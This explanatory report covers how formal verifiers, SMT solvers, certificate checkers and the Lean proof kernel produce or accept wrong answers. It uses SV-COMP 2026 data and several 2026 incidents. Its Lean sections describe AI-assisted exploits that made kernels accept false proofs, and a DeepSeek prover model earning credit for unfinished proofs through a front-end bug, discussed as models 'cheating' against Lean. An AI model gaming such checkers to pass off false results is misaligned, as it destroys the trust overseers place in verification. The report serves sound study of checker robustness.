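Under these scores, a verifier gains on average from answering only if its answer is more than about 94.1 per cent likely to be correct. A True answer that is correct with probability p has an expected score of 2p − 32(1 − p), or 34p − 32, which is above zero only if p exceeds 32/34. The expected score for a False answer is 17p − 16, which gives the same threshold, 16/17. Where SV-COMP requires a witness, the threshold is higher, because a correct answer earns nothing unless its witness is confirmed.

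The penalties discourage guessing, but an unsound verifier that got one answer in twenty wrong would still gain points on average. Guessing can also score well where nearly all the properties hold. SV-COMP (2026) lists 660 true properties and 8 false ones in its category for integer overflow in concurrent programs. A tool that always answered True, without reading the program, would score 2 × 660 − 32 × 8 = 1,064 points there, more than all but two of the real verifiers. The same tool would score far below zero on the error-function tasks in the largest group, ReachSafety, where 3,067 of 14,375 properties are false.

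### Mistakes by the medalists

The table shows the results of the top three verifiers in three of the rankings. An unconfirmed answer is a correct answer that scored no points because no validator confirmed the required witness.

| Ranking | Verifier | Tasks solved | Unconfirmed | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All C tasks | UAutomizer | 16,550 | 736 | 7 | 3 |
| All C tasks | CPAchecker | 21,632 | 930 | 4 | 0 |
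| All C tasks | Symbiotic | 16,158 | 347 | 2 | 3 |
| Concurrent C programs | Deagle | 2,513 | 19 | 1 | 3 |
| Concurrent C programs | Dartagnan | 2,052 | 43 | 3 | 1 |
| Concurrent C programs | iekke | 2,473 | 216 | 44 | 22 |
| Java | JBMC | 1,033 | 315 | 1 | 13 |
| Java | GDart | 920 | 107 | 1 | 1 |
| Java | JLiSA | 617 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

UAutomizer, the verifier that Quokka uses, won overall although CPAchecker solved more tasks, because the overall score weights categories equally regardless of size. Three of UAutomizer's 11,856 True answers were wrong, as were seven of its 5,440 False answers. None of CPAchecker's roughly 14,400 True answers were wrong.

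These proportions are small partly because most of the properties are true, and a wrong proof is possible only when the property is false. One set of 6,789 tasks, nearly half of ReachSafety, contains no false properties. Iekke's 22 wrong proofs make up less than 1 per cent of its answers on concurrent programs, but they cover 3.6 per cent of the 604 false properties in that category. The 3.6 per cent figure matters more for a system whose proposer submits many false candidates.

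A high rank is weak evidence that a verifier is sound. JBMC won the Java ranking despite 13 wrong proofs because it solved far more tasks than JLiSA, which made no mistakes.

Some tools that won no medals did much worse. Infer, which competed without active support from its developers, scored −104,028 on the 6,789 tasks where the property holds. The only possible mistake on those tasks is a false alarm, which loses 16 points, so Infer must have raised at least 6,502 false alarms.

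### Why these counts are not error rates

SV-COMP teams know the benchmark in advance. The competition begins with a training phase, in which teams submit their tools, see the results, fix bugs and submit again. In 2026 the organisers carried out 7.5 million verification runs during this phase, about seven times as many as in one complete run of all the verifiers. The organisers freeze the tasks about two weeks before the phase ends, so teams can debug against the final set. The table shows the mistakes that remained after this phase.

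UAutomizer's three wrong proofs in 11,856 do not give the probability that its next True is wrong. The competition tasks are not a random sample of the programs that people want to verify, and a new program may use a language feature or library function that appears in none of the tasks. The error rate on another collection of programs could be higher or lower, and the competition provides no way to calculate it.

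The expected answers can also be wrong. SV-COMP lets teams challenge them, and the organisers exclude tasks that change after the freeze. CHC-COMP (2025) is a competition for solvers of a type of logical formula that many verifiers use. Its organiser told participants that the solvers had disagreed on some benchmarks, and a colleague then had to work out the right answers and justify them.

### Witnesses and their validators

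Outside a competition, a user with a new program has no expected answer to compare with the verifier's, and has to rely on other evidence, such as the witness. A True answer comes with a correctness witness, which contains invariants that the verifier found. A validator tries to show that these invariants hold and imply the property. A False answer comes with a violation witness, which describes an execution that violates the property, and the validator tries to reproduce that execution.

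Validators get fewer resources than verifiers, with 7 GB of memory, two processing units, and 5 minutes for a correctness witness or 90 seconds for a violation witness. The organisers cut the limit for correctness witnesses from 15 minutes to encourage witnesses that are much easier to check than the original task. An answer scores if at least one validator confirms its witness. Some verifiers lose many points because of this requirement. ESBMC-kind made no mistakes in ReachSafety, but about a quarter of its correct answers there went unconfirmed.

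Validators are also complicated programs, and they make mistakes. Across the C tasks, UAutomizer, as a validator, judged 74,061 correctness witnesses correctly and wrongly confirmed 11. CPAchecker wrongly confirmed two and wrongly rejected 16, while Goblint judged 52,863 correctly and made no mistakes. MetaVal, which won the validation ranking for ReachSafety, wrongly confirmed 17 witnesses in that group alone. For violation witnesses in the newer formats, CPAchecker wrongly confirmed eight and wrongly rejected 131. Witch, the leading validator for these, wrongly confirmed none and wrongly rejected 24. Other validators did far worse, including LIV, whose overall score for correctness witnesses was −65,595 in the results of SV-COMP (2026).

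The organisers know for certain how a validator should respond to a witness only when someone wrote the witness by hand for this purpose or when it came with a verifier's wrong answer. A correct answer can still come with a bad witness, such as a false invariant for a safe program. For witnesses that come with correct answers, SV-COMP therefore settles the expected response by a vote among the validators that reached a decision. At least two must vote and at least 75 per cent must agree, so a vote of two or three validators has to be unanimous.

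A vote is weaker evidence than an independently known answer, because validators can share a mistake. For example, three of the nine validators for correctness witnesses come from the University of Freiburg. If most of the voters are wrong, SV-COMP counts a validator that was right as wrong. When the voters disagree too much, or too few decide, SV-COMP drops the witness from the scoring. It dropped 30,448 correctness witnesses and kept 105,754, so the counts leave out many of the hardest cases. Beyer and Strejček acknowledge that the numbers of wrong confirmations and rejections are not completely objective.

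SV-COMP does not support correctness witnesses for memory safety, memory cleanup or data races, or for error-function tasks that involve arrays, floating-point numbers or dynamically allocated data structures. For termination and most other properties of concurrent programs, validators examine the witnesses experimentally, and the results do not affect the score. Java has the same gap. The wrong proofs by iekke and JBMC all occurred in categories where a True needed no confirmed witness. By contrast, every C and Java category supports violation witnesses, so a False must always come with evidence.

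### Why verifiers make mistakes

Beyer and Strejček report how many answers were wrong but do not trace the causes. Some causes are well known from how verifiers work.

A verifier may simplify the language, as in the false proof about Math.abs that treated Java's int as unbounded. Modeling the language exactly is also hard because, as Beyer and Strejček point out, C and Java lack a clear formal semantics (a mathematical definition of what every program does). Two verifiers can therefore interpret the same program differently. The 2026 competition included 254 trial tasks in SV-LIB, a new format with a precise definition.

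Loops are another source of errors. Bounded model checking replaces a loop with a fixed number of copies of its body and searches the result for a violation. In the earlier loop, x starts at 0 and grows by 4 on each pass, and the false goal is that x is never 28. The violation occurs on the eighth pass, so a search of the first five misses it. To answer True soundly, the verifier must also show that the loop cannot begin a sixth pass. Otherwise, it must answer Unknown or use another argument.

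One such argument is k-induction, which ESBMC-kind uses. The verifier checks the first k passes, then shows that after any k passes in a row without a violation, the next pass has none either. Together these steps cover every pass, so the result does not depend on where the search stopped.

Developers also leave out language features deliberately. A Java program, for instance, can use reflection to choose which method to call based on text it receives while running. Without information about the text, a sound analysis must allow for every method the text could name, which can produce many false alarms or make the analysis too slow to finish. *In Defense of Soundiness* (Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues, 2015) argues that practical whole-program analyses almost always make such omissions, and that many uses do not need full soundness. It calls an analysis "soundy" if it handles most of a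 language soundly but leaves out a few well-identified features, and it asks researchers to state which features they leave out.

Ignoring a feature is reasonable in a tool that looks for bugs, since finding most of them is useful. It is harder to justify when a True serves as a guarantee, especially if a learned proposer keeps trying until the checker accepts something. The proposer may end up using the ignored feature without anyone intending it. A checker can avoid this by answering Unknown whenever a program uses a feature it does not model.

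### Bugs in the underlying solvers

Even if the verifier translates a program correctly, the solver it uses can give a wrong answer. Most verifiers use SMT solvers, which extend satisfiability solving from yes-or-no variables to numbers, arrays and other kinds of data. When a verifier uses the solver to check whether a violation exists, a wrong "unsat" leads to a wrong proof, and a wrong "sat" can cause a false alarm. If the solver crashes, the verifier usually just fails to give an answer.

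Researchers look for these bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs. *Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) used GPT-4 to write programs that generate pieces of formulas, and inserted these pieces into formulas that had exposed bugs before. It ran about ten million formulas through the solvers Z3 and cvc5 and looked for crashes and disagreements. If one solver answers "sat" and the other "unsat", at least one is wrong, and testing whether the values from the "sat" solver satisfy the formula often shows which.

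Sun and colleagues reported 45 bugs, and the developers confirmed 43 and fixed 40. Thirty-five of the 45 were crashes, six made the solver return values that did not satisfy the formula, and four were soundness bugs. Most affected only development versions, but three bugs in Z3 had gone unnoticed for more than six years. This method cannot detect an error that every solver makes.

More recent work has continued to find bugs. *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026) describes a six-month campaign in which developers confirmed 18 new bugs in Z3 and 19 in cvc5. One made Z3 return "sat" for an unsatisfiable formula that combined integers with a cosine. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) gives an example of the more dangerous error, a wrong "unsat". In the example formula, a set B must contain 0, may otherwise contain only numbers from 0 to 3, and must have four elements in its union with itself.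 The set {0, 1, 2, 3} satisfies the formula, but Z3 with its default settings returns "unsat". Philipp also found wrong "unsat" answers from the solvers Boolector and Bitwuzla, and from clasp, which handles a different type of logic program.

Other verification tools have similar problems. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that fuzzing led developers to find and fix fifty bugs in Frama-C, the verifier behind Loopy and Loris. Fuzzing also exposed soundness bugs in commercial tools that hardware companies use to approve chip designs. These findings show that soundness bugs occur in mature tools, but not how often an ordinary verification task triggers one, since fuzzers are designed to generate unusual inputs.

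### Proofs for "unsat" answers

An "unsat" answer is much harder to confirm than a "sat" answer. In the Pseudo-Boolean Competition, solvers look for values of 0 or 1 that satisfy constraints such as x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2. A claimed solution is easy to test, as in the competition for neural-network verifiers, but the ordinary check on an "unsat" answer is only whether another solver has found a solution. The results page *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026) therefore warns that such an answer "is not reliable".

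The Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026) has stricter rules than SV-COMP. One wrong answer in a category removes a solver from that category's ranking, although a wrong "unsat" leads to removal only if someone discovers it.

A proof can fill this gap. A formula over yes-or-no variables has finitely many possible assignments, so if it is unsatisfiable, a finite proof always exists, although it may be enormous. Consider the four conditions "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y". A proof in LRAT, a common format, takes two steps:

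- Derive x from the first two conditions. If x were false, the first would require y to be true, and the second would then fail.
- Derive a contradiction from x and the last two conditions. Since x is true, the third requires y to be true, and the fourth then fails.

Each step lists the conditions it uses, in order, so the checker never has to search. This makes the checker simple enough for researchers to prove it correct. *PBLean* describes how the proof assistant Lean can import such certificates and turn them into theorems that Lean's small core checks.

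The Pseudo-Boolean Competition has separate tracks for solvers that write proofs, which are checked by two programs, VeriPB and CakePB. The SAT Competition (2026) uses the same pair. There, VeriPB first rewrites the proof in a more restricted format, and CakePB then checks the result. According to slides from the Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026), the best solver in the certified decision track found 143 solutions and gave 244 "unsat" answers with certified proofs. It gave five more "unsat" answers without certified proofs. Writing proofs had little effect on how many problems this solver solved, since the version without them solved 393 instead of 392. Checking is more demanding, and the organisers allowed five hours to check each proof, compared with one hour for the solver. Each proof could be up to 100 GB, and the solvers produced more than 5 TB of proofs in total.

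Certificates for SMT solvers are harder to produce because they must justify reasoning about data as well as logic. For linear arithmetic, the certificate can list a multiplier for each inequality. Given x ≥ 2, y ≥ 1 and x + y ≤ 2, the checker adds the first two to get x + y ≥ 3, which contradicts the third. Other steps, including those that simplify the formula before the solver starts, need their own rules.

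Philipp had AI agents extend Z3 to write such certificates and build formally verified programs to check them. He tested the result on Verus, a verifier for Rust programs that accepts a function when Z3 answers "unsat" to every query about it. The checkers certified all 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages in about the time Verus took to verify the packages. The agents had designed the certificate format for these packages, which consisted of examples and the checkers' own code, so it may not cover features that other programs use.

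### What certificates leave in the trusted base

With these certificates, the user no longer has to trust Z3 or the AI agents that wrote the checkers. A separate tool also validates the last step of Verus's translation, which turns its internal representation into formulas. The user must still trust the proof assistant and compilers behind the checkers, the code that reads the input, the earlier translation steps, and the specifications. Philipp describes failures in several of these.

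The proof checker can itself be wrong. Philipp found that drat-trim, a widely used checker that has not been formally verified, treats a number with a leading zero as octal, so it reads −010 as −8. If a formula requires variable 8 to be true and variable 10 to be false, and the second requirement is written as −010, drat-trim finds a contradiction and accepts a proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. Two other checkers also accepted proofs that satisfiable formulas were unsatisfiable. Formal verification rules out such errors only if the specification covers how the checker reads its input.

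A valid proof can also concern the wrong problem. SMT solvers accept commands that add temporary assumptions and later withdraw them. Sundance, a solver that writes proofs, ignored the withdrawals. It could therefore derive a contradiction from a withdrawn assumption, answer "unsat" and supply a proof. Philipp's verified checker accepted the proof because the proof was correct for the formula Sundance had constructed. To prevent this, the checker has to read the original problem itself and make sure the proof uses only assumptions still in force.

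The error can also occur before the solver receives anything. Philipp knew of three bugs in the version of Verus he used that let an ordinary program verify a false claim. In these cases, Verus produces a formula that is unsatisfiable, Z3 correctly answers "unsat", and the certificate passes, even though the claim is false.

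## False proofs accepted by the Lean proof assistant in 2026

Proof assistants pass every proof, whatever produced it, through a small program called the kernel, which reduces what a user has to trust. In July 2026, the kernel of Lean, a proof assistant popular with AI companies, accepted a false disproof of a famous conjecture. By mid-September, people working with AI models had found several other ways to make Lean accept falsehoods.

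### How a kernel checks a proof

A Lean user states a theorem and usually writes its proof as a series of tactics, which are commands such as "use induction" or "simplify". The front end, a large body of software, runs the tactics and produces a proof term, a full record of the argument in Lean's logic. The kernel then checks the term against that logic's rules. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that users do not need to trust the rest of the software, because the kernel will reject any invalid proof that a faulty tactic produces. Likewise, when a language model writes the tactics, it proposes a proof and the kernel checks it.

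This design follows the de Bruijn criterion, which requires a proof assistant to produce proofs that a small, independent program can check.

Lean's kernel checks proofs by checking types. A type, such as "whole number" or "text", describes what kind of value an expression has. In Lean, a statement is also a type, and its proofs are the values of that type. For example, a proof of "if A, then A" is a function that takes a proof of A and returns it, and the kernel confirms that the function's output has type A. An expression is ill-typed if its parts do not fit together, such as a function on numbers applied to text. A kernel that accepts an ill-typed expression may accept a value as proof of a statement that the value does not prove.

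The statement False is a type with no values, so a sound kernel never accepts a proof of it. If a kernel did accept one, every other statement would become provable. Suppose we could prove both P and "not P". From P, we can conclude "P or Q" for any statement Q. Since "not P" rules out the first option, Q must be true. A fault in an obscure part of the kernel can therefore produce a proof of any mathematical statement, or of any safety property of a program.

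### Lean's recommended checks

Lean's official guidance, the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. It then describes four checks, from weakest to strongest:

- Blue check marks in the editor show that the kernel has accepted a proof of the theorem. They appear even if the proof relies on another theorem that is unfinished.
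- The axiom listing prints every axiom, or unproved assumption, on which the theorem depends. Three axioms are a standard part of Lean's logic. An unfinished proof appears as a fourth, sorryAx, after the placeholder "sorry" that users write for a missing step.
- A replay tool, lean4checker, reads the stored proofs and passes them through the kernel again. This catches code that added a theorem without sending it to the kernel.
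- The comparator tool compares a submitted proof with a trusted file that contains only the statement to be proved. It confirms that the two statements match, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that every kernel the user has selected accepts it.

The stronger checks are needed because a Lean file can contain metaprograms, which run while Lean processes the file. Mathematicians use them to add notation and tactics, but a metaprogram can also change what a statement means or interfere with the software around the kernel. Comparator therefore builds the submitted file in an isolated sandbox and exports the proof as plain data. The kernels check this data outside the sandbox, where the metaprograms cannot reach them.

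### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture, which is nearly a century old, holds that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by three and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof in Lean that he had produced with AI assistance. Kumar is a co-author of Candle, a proof checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, he used the disproof as a cheeky part of his company's launch. Lean's kernel accepted the file, which contained no "sorry", and so did nanoda, a separate Lean kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

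On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. The developers pushed a fix an hour after the report, and Lean 4.32.2, dated the same day, includes it. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, later described the events in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

The bug was in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types. Users define an inductive type by listing the ways to build its values. A natural number, for instance, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. The definition is nested if it uses the new type inside an existing one, as when a tree consists of a list of smaller trees. For such a tree, the kernel generates an auxiliary type to stand in for "list of trees".

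Some types have a phantom parameter, which is part of the type's description but does not appear in the data it stores. The kernel dropped phantom parameters when it generated the auxiliary type, so it never checked their contents. A metaprogram could put an ill-typed expression in one and use it to derive False.

In this case the front end was stricter than the kernel. The front end checks phantom parameters and would have rejected the definition in ordinary source code, but Kumar's file used a metaprogram to send it directly to the kernel. De Moura called the fault an implementation bug rather than a flaw in the theory behind Lean.

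Most of the recommended checks could not catch the bug because they rely on the same kernel. Jonathan Brossard built his own proof that 0 = 1 and reports in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026) that the axiom listing showed no axioms and that replaying the proof through the kernel did not expose the error. Comparator would also have accepted such a proof, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*. Its sandbox protects the kernel from interference, but the exported data alone was enough to make the kernel accept a false proof. The sample configuration that Lean publishes for comparator leaves nanoda off, so a user who copied it would have relied on the official kernel alone.

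Nanoda did check phantom parameters, but the version that accepted Kumar's file was a week old and had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracted a field from a structure, this version did not check that the expression named the right type of structure. The disproof put an expression with this error in the one place that the official kernel did not inspect, so both checkers missed it.

Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was available a week before Gopinathan's report. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would therefore have rejected the disproof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

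### Other kernel bugs in 2026

A week earlier, on 22 July, Lean 4.32.1 fixed a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel rejected free variables in theorems and ordinary definitions but not in opaque definitions, whose contents Lean hides from later proofs. A free variable is a name that gets its meaning from the surrounding argument, such as n after "let n be a number". A finished definition must not contain one, because the surrounding argument is no longer there to give it a meaning.

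A metaprogram could use this gap to prove False only if it ran in the same process as the kernel, so Comparator was safe even when it used only the official kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* adds that metaprograms running in that process already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

The July reports led to a wider review of the kernel. Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, fixed several more bugs. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)*, most of them did not affect comparator, but one did unless the user had also enabled an external kernel such as nanoda.

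Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove False. Lean version 4.34.0, released on 14 September, fixed them, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* describes each one.

One bug came from a shortcut for checking whether two expressions are equal by definition, which the kernel often has to do. The kernel's test never confirms a false equality, but it misses some true ones, so it may confirm that A equals B and that B equals C but fail to confirm that A equals C. To save time, the kernel stored confirmed equalities in groups and treated everything in a group as equal. Whether it accepted that A equals C therefore depended on which equalities it had already confirmed. A crafted input used this inconsistency to derive False. An OpenAI agent built two exploits from the bug, and nanoda caught both.

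Another bug affected the kernel's limits on what information can be extracted from the data inside a proof. To apply these limits, the kernel must determine whether a given value is a proof. When it could not, it treated the value as not a proof and lifted the limits. It should have rejected the expression. Nanoda had the same bug, but Lean's developers believe that Lean4Lean, another kernel, did not.

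The remaining bug was in the runtime, the code that manages memory for Lean programs. The runtime counts the references to each object with a 32-bit counter, and an attacker could make this counter overflow. Lean could then free memory that the kernel was still using. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, the attacker could use this to prove False. Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda, were not affected.

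In 2026, people using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also found seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq, another widely used proof assistant.

### Compiled code that disagreed with the logic

A theorem can have blue check marks and still be false even if the kernel has no bug. Lean lets users prove a statement about a computation by native evaluation, which compiles and runs the computation. This is much faster than having the kernel work through each step, but the kernel accepts the result as an axiom, so the user also has to trust the compiler and the compiled code.

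The security company Trail of Bits found a case where the compiled code was wrong while using GPT-5.6 to test a new method of code review, and describes it in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*. The bug was in a function that extracts a slice of a text string. For a one-byte slice at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. The kernel could therefore prove that the slice was empty, while native evaluation could show that it was not. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, and Trail of Bits used this one to write a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem.

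The axiom listing shows that this proof uses native evaluation, because each use adds an axiom with "native" in its name. Comparator would also reject the proof unless the user had permitted that axiom. Lean's developers fixed the memory error behind the bug about three hours after the report, and fixed the mismatch between the code and the logic five days after the report.

### DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and a front end that misreported

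An earlier incident shows how a model can get credit for a proof that the kernel never accepted. In April 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a pair of models that write Lean proofs. During reinforcement learning, a proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 if not. Ren, Shao and colleagues tested both models on PutnamBench, 658 problems from a university mathematics competition, using Lean 4.9.0 (*DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, 2025).

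The 671-billion-parameter model solved 49 problems. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 13 that the larger one had not, which Ren and colleagues called unexpected. They noticed that the smaller model often used Cardinal.toNat, a function that turns the size of a set into a natural number, and presented this as a skill it had discovered through reinforcement learning.

In an online discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) pointed out that Cardinal.toNat was suspicious because it could help trigger a known bug involving apply?, a tactic that searches Lean's library for a fact that would complete the current step. If apply? finds nothing, it leaves a placeholder, and Lean should warn that the proof is unfinished. The warning could disappear if the proof also mixed up universe levels, the ranks that Lean gives to types to prevent paradoxes, and Cardinal.toNat is one way to change the level.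 When the warning disappeared, Lean reported success although no theorem had passed the kernel's normal check.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) attributes at least three of DeepSeek's claimed proofs to this bug. Two were the small model's solutions to PutnamBench problems, and one was from miniF2F, a set of mostly school-level competition problems. The paper does not account for all 13 of the small model's extra solutions. The DeepSeek researchers later documented the bug, according to *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), and *Prover Agent* (2025) notes that the second version of their paper corrects for it. Lean 4.20.0 fixed the bug.

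*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* prints another of the small model's attempts, this one at a problem from the 1997 competition. The attempt looks like an ordinary proof by induction and compiles without an error. For the induction step, which contains most of the argument, the model wrote a list of tactics for Lean to try in order, ending with `apply?`. The other tactics failed, so the step had no proof. The axiom listing for this theorem includes `sorryAx`.

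The Collatz disproof was a more serious failure than DeepSeek's apparent proofs because the kernel itself wrongly accepted it, and running the kernel again would have given the same result. DeepSeek's apparent proofs succeeded only because the front end's report was misleading, and anyone could expose the printed proof by having Lean list its axioms.

| Fault | What failed | A check that still held |
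|---|---|---|
| apply? in Lean 4.9 | Front end | Axiom listing, in the printed example |
| Free variables, 22 July | Official kernel | Comparator |
| Phantom parameters, 28 July | Official kernel | Up-to-date nanoda |
| String slicing | Compiled code | Axiom listing |
| Stored equalities, September | Official kernel | Nanoda |
| Proof or data, September | Official kernel and nanoda | Probably Lean4Lean |
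| Reference counter, September | Lean's runtime | Kernels that do not use the runtime |

### When a second kernel helps

Requiring two kernels to accept a proof is strong protection against accidents, since a faulty tactic is unlikely to produce an error that two separately written programs both miss. Disagreements between kernels also expose bugs, as disagreements between solvers do.

The protection is weaker against someone who is trying to get a false proof accepted. An attacker may be able to write a single proof that exploits a different bug in each kernel, as Kumar's file did. Users who rely on several kernels therefore need to keep all of them up to date, since an attacker who has found a bug in one could combine it with a published bug in another.

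Kernels can also share bugs because they share code or a design. Lean4Lean, which Mario Carneiro introduced in *Lean4Lean* (2024), is a kernel for Lean written in Lean. It can check all of mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and Carneiro and others are working on a formal proof that it is correct. But its code for inductive types was ported from the official kernel, so it inherited the phantom-parameter bug. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, nested inductive types are also among the last parts that the correctness proof has yet to cover. In July, nanoda gave better protection than Lean4Lean because Bailey's code handled these types differently.

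The Lean Kernel Arena is a public website that compares kernels by running them on valid proofs, which they should accept, and invalid proofs, which they should reject. Anyone can submit a kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* describes an invalid test that defines the natural numbers with a wrong rule for recursion. A kernel should derive the rule itself and check the supplied rule against it. A faulty kernel compares the supplied rule with itself instead, so it finds a match and accepts a proof of False.

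Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* reports that an experimental variant of nanoda accepted 100 of 102 valid tests and rejected all 49 invalid ones. This is limited evidence of soundness, since the invalid tests cover only faults that somebody has already thought of. A crash can also count as a correct rejection, because for nanoda the site does not distinguish a rejected proof from other failures.

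Lean's developers have since added a "paranoid" setting to comparator that checks a proof with several kernels, and the Lean Language Reference recommends it for any proof that may be malicious. Lean also ships with nanoda, Lean4Lean and two kernels that have correctness proofs, con-leche and con-ron. Even with several kernels, users have to trust comparator's code, the sandbox and Lean's logic, and assume that no invalid proof can pass all the kernels.

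Specialists disagree about whether this will be enough. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two of them, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether, within a year, an AI-generated proof of an apparently important result will pass comparator and mislead experienced Lean programmers for at least 48 hours. Max expects it to happen because AI companies train models against Lean, which tends to produce models that cheat. Thomas also expects models to find more bugs, but thinks experts will spot the cheating quickly because Lean gives them many ways to examine a suspicious proof. For example, Lean reports an error if someone writes out the faulty definition from the Collatz file as ordinary source code.

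### The dispute over the size of the kernel

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, responded to the Collatz case in a post on his blog, Machine Logic, titled *Why is it all in the kernel?*. He acknowledged that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. But Isabelle's main logic, unlike Lean's, has no built-in rules for inductive types. Software outside the kernel constructs them from simpler definitions, and the kernel checks the construction like any other proof. A mistake in that software makes the construction fail, whereas a mistake in Lean's handling of inductive types can make False provable.

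De Moura and his colleagues regard Lean's kernel as small already, and June slides from Lean (2026) list this among the system's strengths. The current kernel does more than Lean 3's, partly for speed. It has built-in support for large numbers, nested inductive types and extracting fields from structures. *Lean4Lean* acknowledges that developers introduced soundness bugs while adding these features.

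De Moura also commented on the Collatz bug that such attacks are "going to keep happening" and that AI models are very good at exploiting kernel bugs. His team has responded by adding more checks to the kernel and supporting other kernels, without removing the complicated features. According to the postmortem, independent checking still works, since the Collatz disproof needed two different bugs in two programs.

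Paulson's approach would probably have prevented the Collatz disproof, because the error was in code that a smaller kernel would not contain. It would not have prevented the bug in which a counter wrapped around, because that counter was in the runtime beneath the kernel, and a runtime fault can affect a kernel of any size. Separate kernels can help guard against runtime faults if they use different runtimes, but each additional kernel is another complicated program to maintain.

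Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, combined the two approaches in a tool called lean-inductive-models, which translates inductive types into simpler definitions that a simpler kernel could check. Lean's own kernel can keep its fast built-in rules, while the translation provides a separate check on their results. The tool caught both exploits of the stored-equality bug.

### Why the major proofs of 2026 still stand

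A kernel bug can let Lean accept a false proof, but it does not invalidate existing proofs. The kernel bugs that Lean fixed in July and September all required deliberately constructed input that ordinary Lean source code would not produce. Anyone can recheck an existing proof with the corrected kernels. A valid proof will normally pass, perhaps after small changes for the new version, and one that relies on a fixed bug will fail.

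Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, published in September 2026, runs to 13 million lines of Lean. AI agents wrote it and nobody can read all of it, so under Lean's guidance it needs the strictest checks. However, Trail of Bits' joke proof is no reason to doubt it, since the joke proof depends on an axiom that the listing reveals. The theorem also does not depend on Lean, because Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, and mathematicians had examined the argument for three decades before Anthropic's work confirmed it.

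The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was a new result, so no earlier human proof supported it. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a basic version of the satisfiability problem, takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI published its refutation in October 2026 with a machine-checked Lean proof, and Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. People can check these proofs by reading them, so confidence in the result no longer depends on any kernel, compiler or runtime.

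Human-readable proofs also help people check whether a formal statement means what they think it means, which no kernel can check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined five sets of Lean problems, along with modified versions of them, and found 398 defects that they could confirm mechanically. Some statements were false, and others were trivially provable because their assumptions contradicted each other. Statements can also go wrong because of Lean's conventions, under which 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers and any number divided by zero is zero. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, so a mistake of this kind would be easy to see. A formal claim about an algorithm's running time on every possible input needs many more definitions, and a reader who understands the human-readable proof can tell whether those definitions describe the algorithm correctly.

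## Test suites and language models used as checkers

Verifiers such as UAutomizer and proof kernels such as Lean's are designed to be sound, so a wrong True from one of them is a bug that can be fixed. Most of what language models produce never goes through such a checker. Usually a program is run on a set of tests, or a second model judges whether an answer looks right. Both methods can accept a wrong candidate while working as intended.

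A test suite accepts any program that gives the right results on the tested inputs, whatever it does on others. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives an example from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks. One task is to return only the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a function that also turns each number into an integer, so 2.5 would become 2. The function passes the original tests because they contain only integers. A language model used as a checker can consider any input, but its verdict is a prediction, so its approval does not guarantee that the program is correct.

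Researchers in this area usually call the acceptance of a wrong candidate a false positive, but "false acceptance" is clearer.

### What an acceptance is worth

Suppose that a proposer's candidates are correct with probability p, and that the checker accepts correct candidates at rate t and wrong ones at rate f. A share pt of all candidates is then both correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. The share of accepted candidates that are correct is therefore

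pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

If a checker is sound for True, f is zero and the share of accepted candidates that are correct is 1, however poor the proposer. If f is above zero, the share depends heavily on the proposer. Suppose a checker accepts every correct candidate and one wrong candidate in twenty, so t = 1 and f = 0.05. If p = 0.2, a thousand candidates include 200 correct ones, which all pass, and 800 wrong ones, of which 40 pass. About 83 per cent of the accepted candidates are then correct. If p = 0.01, only 10 correct candidates pass, along with about 50 wrong ones, and the share drops to 17 per cent.

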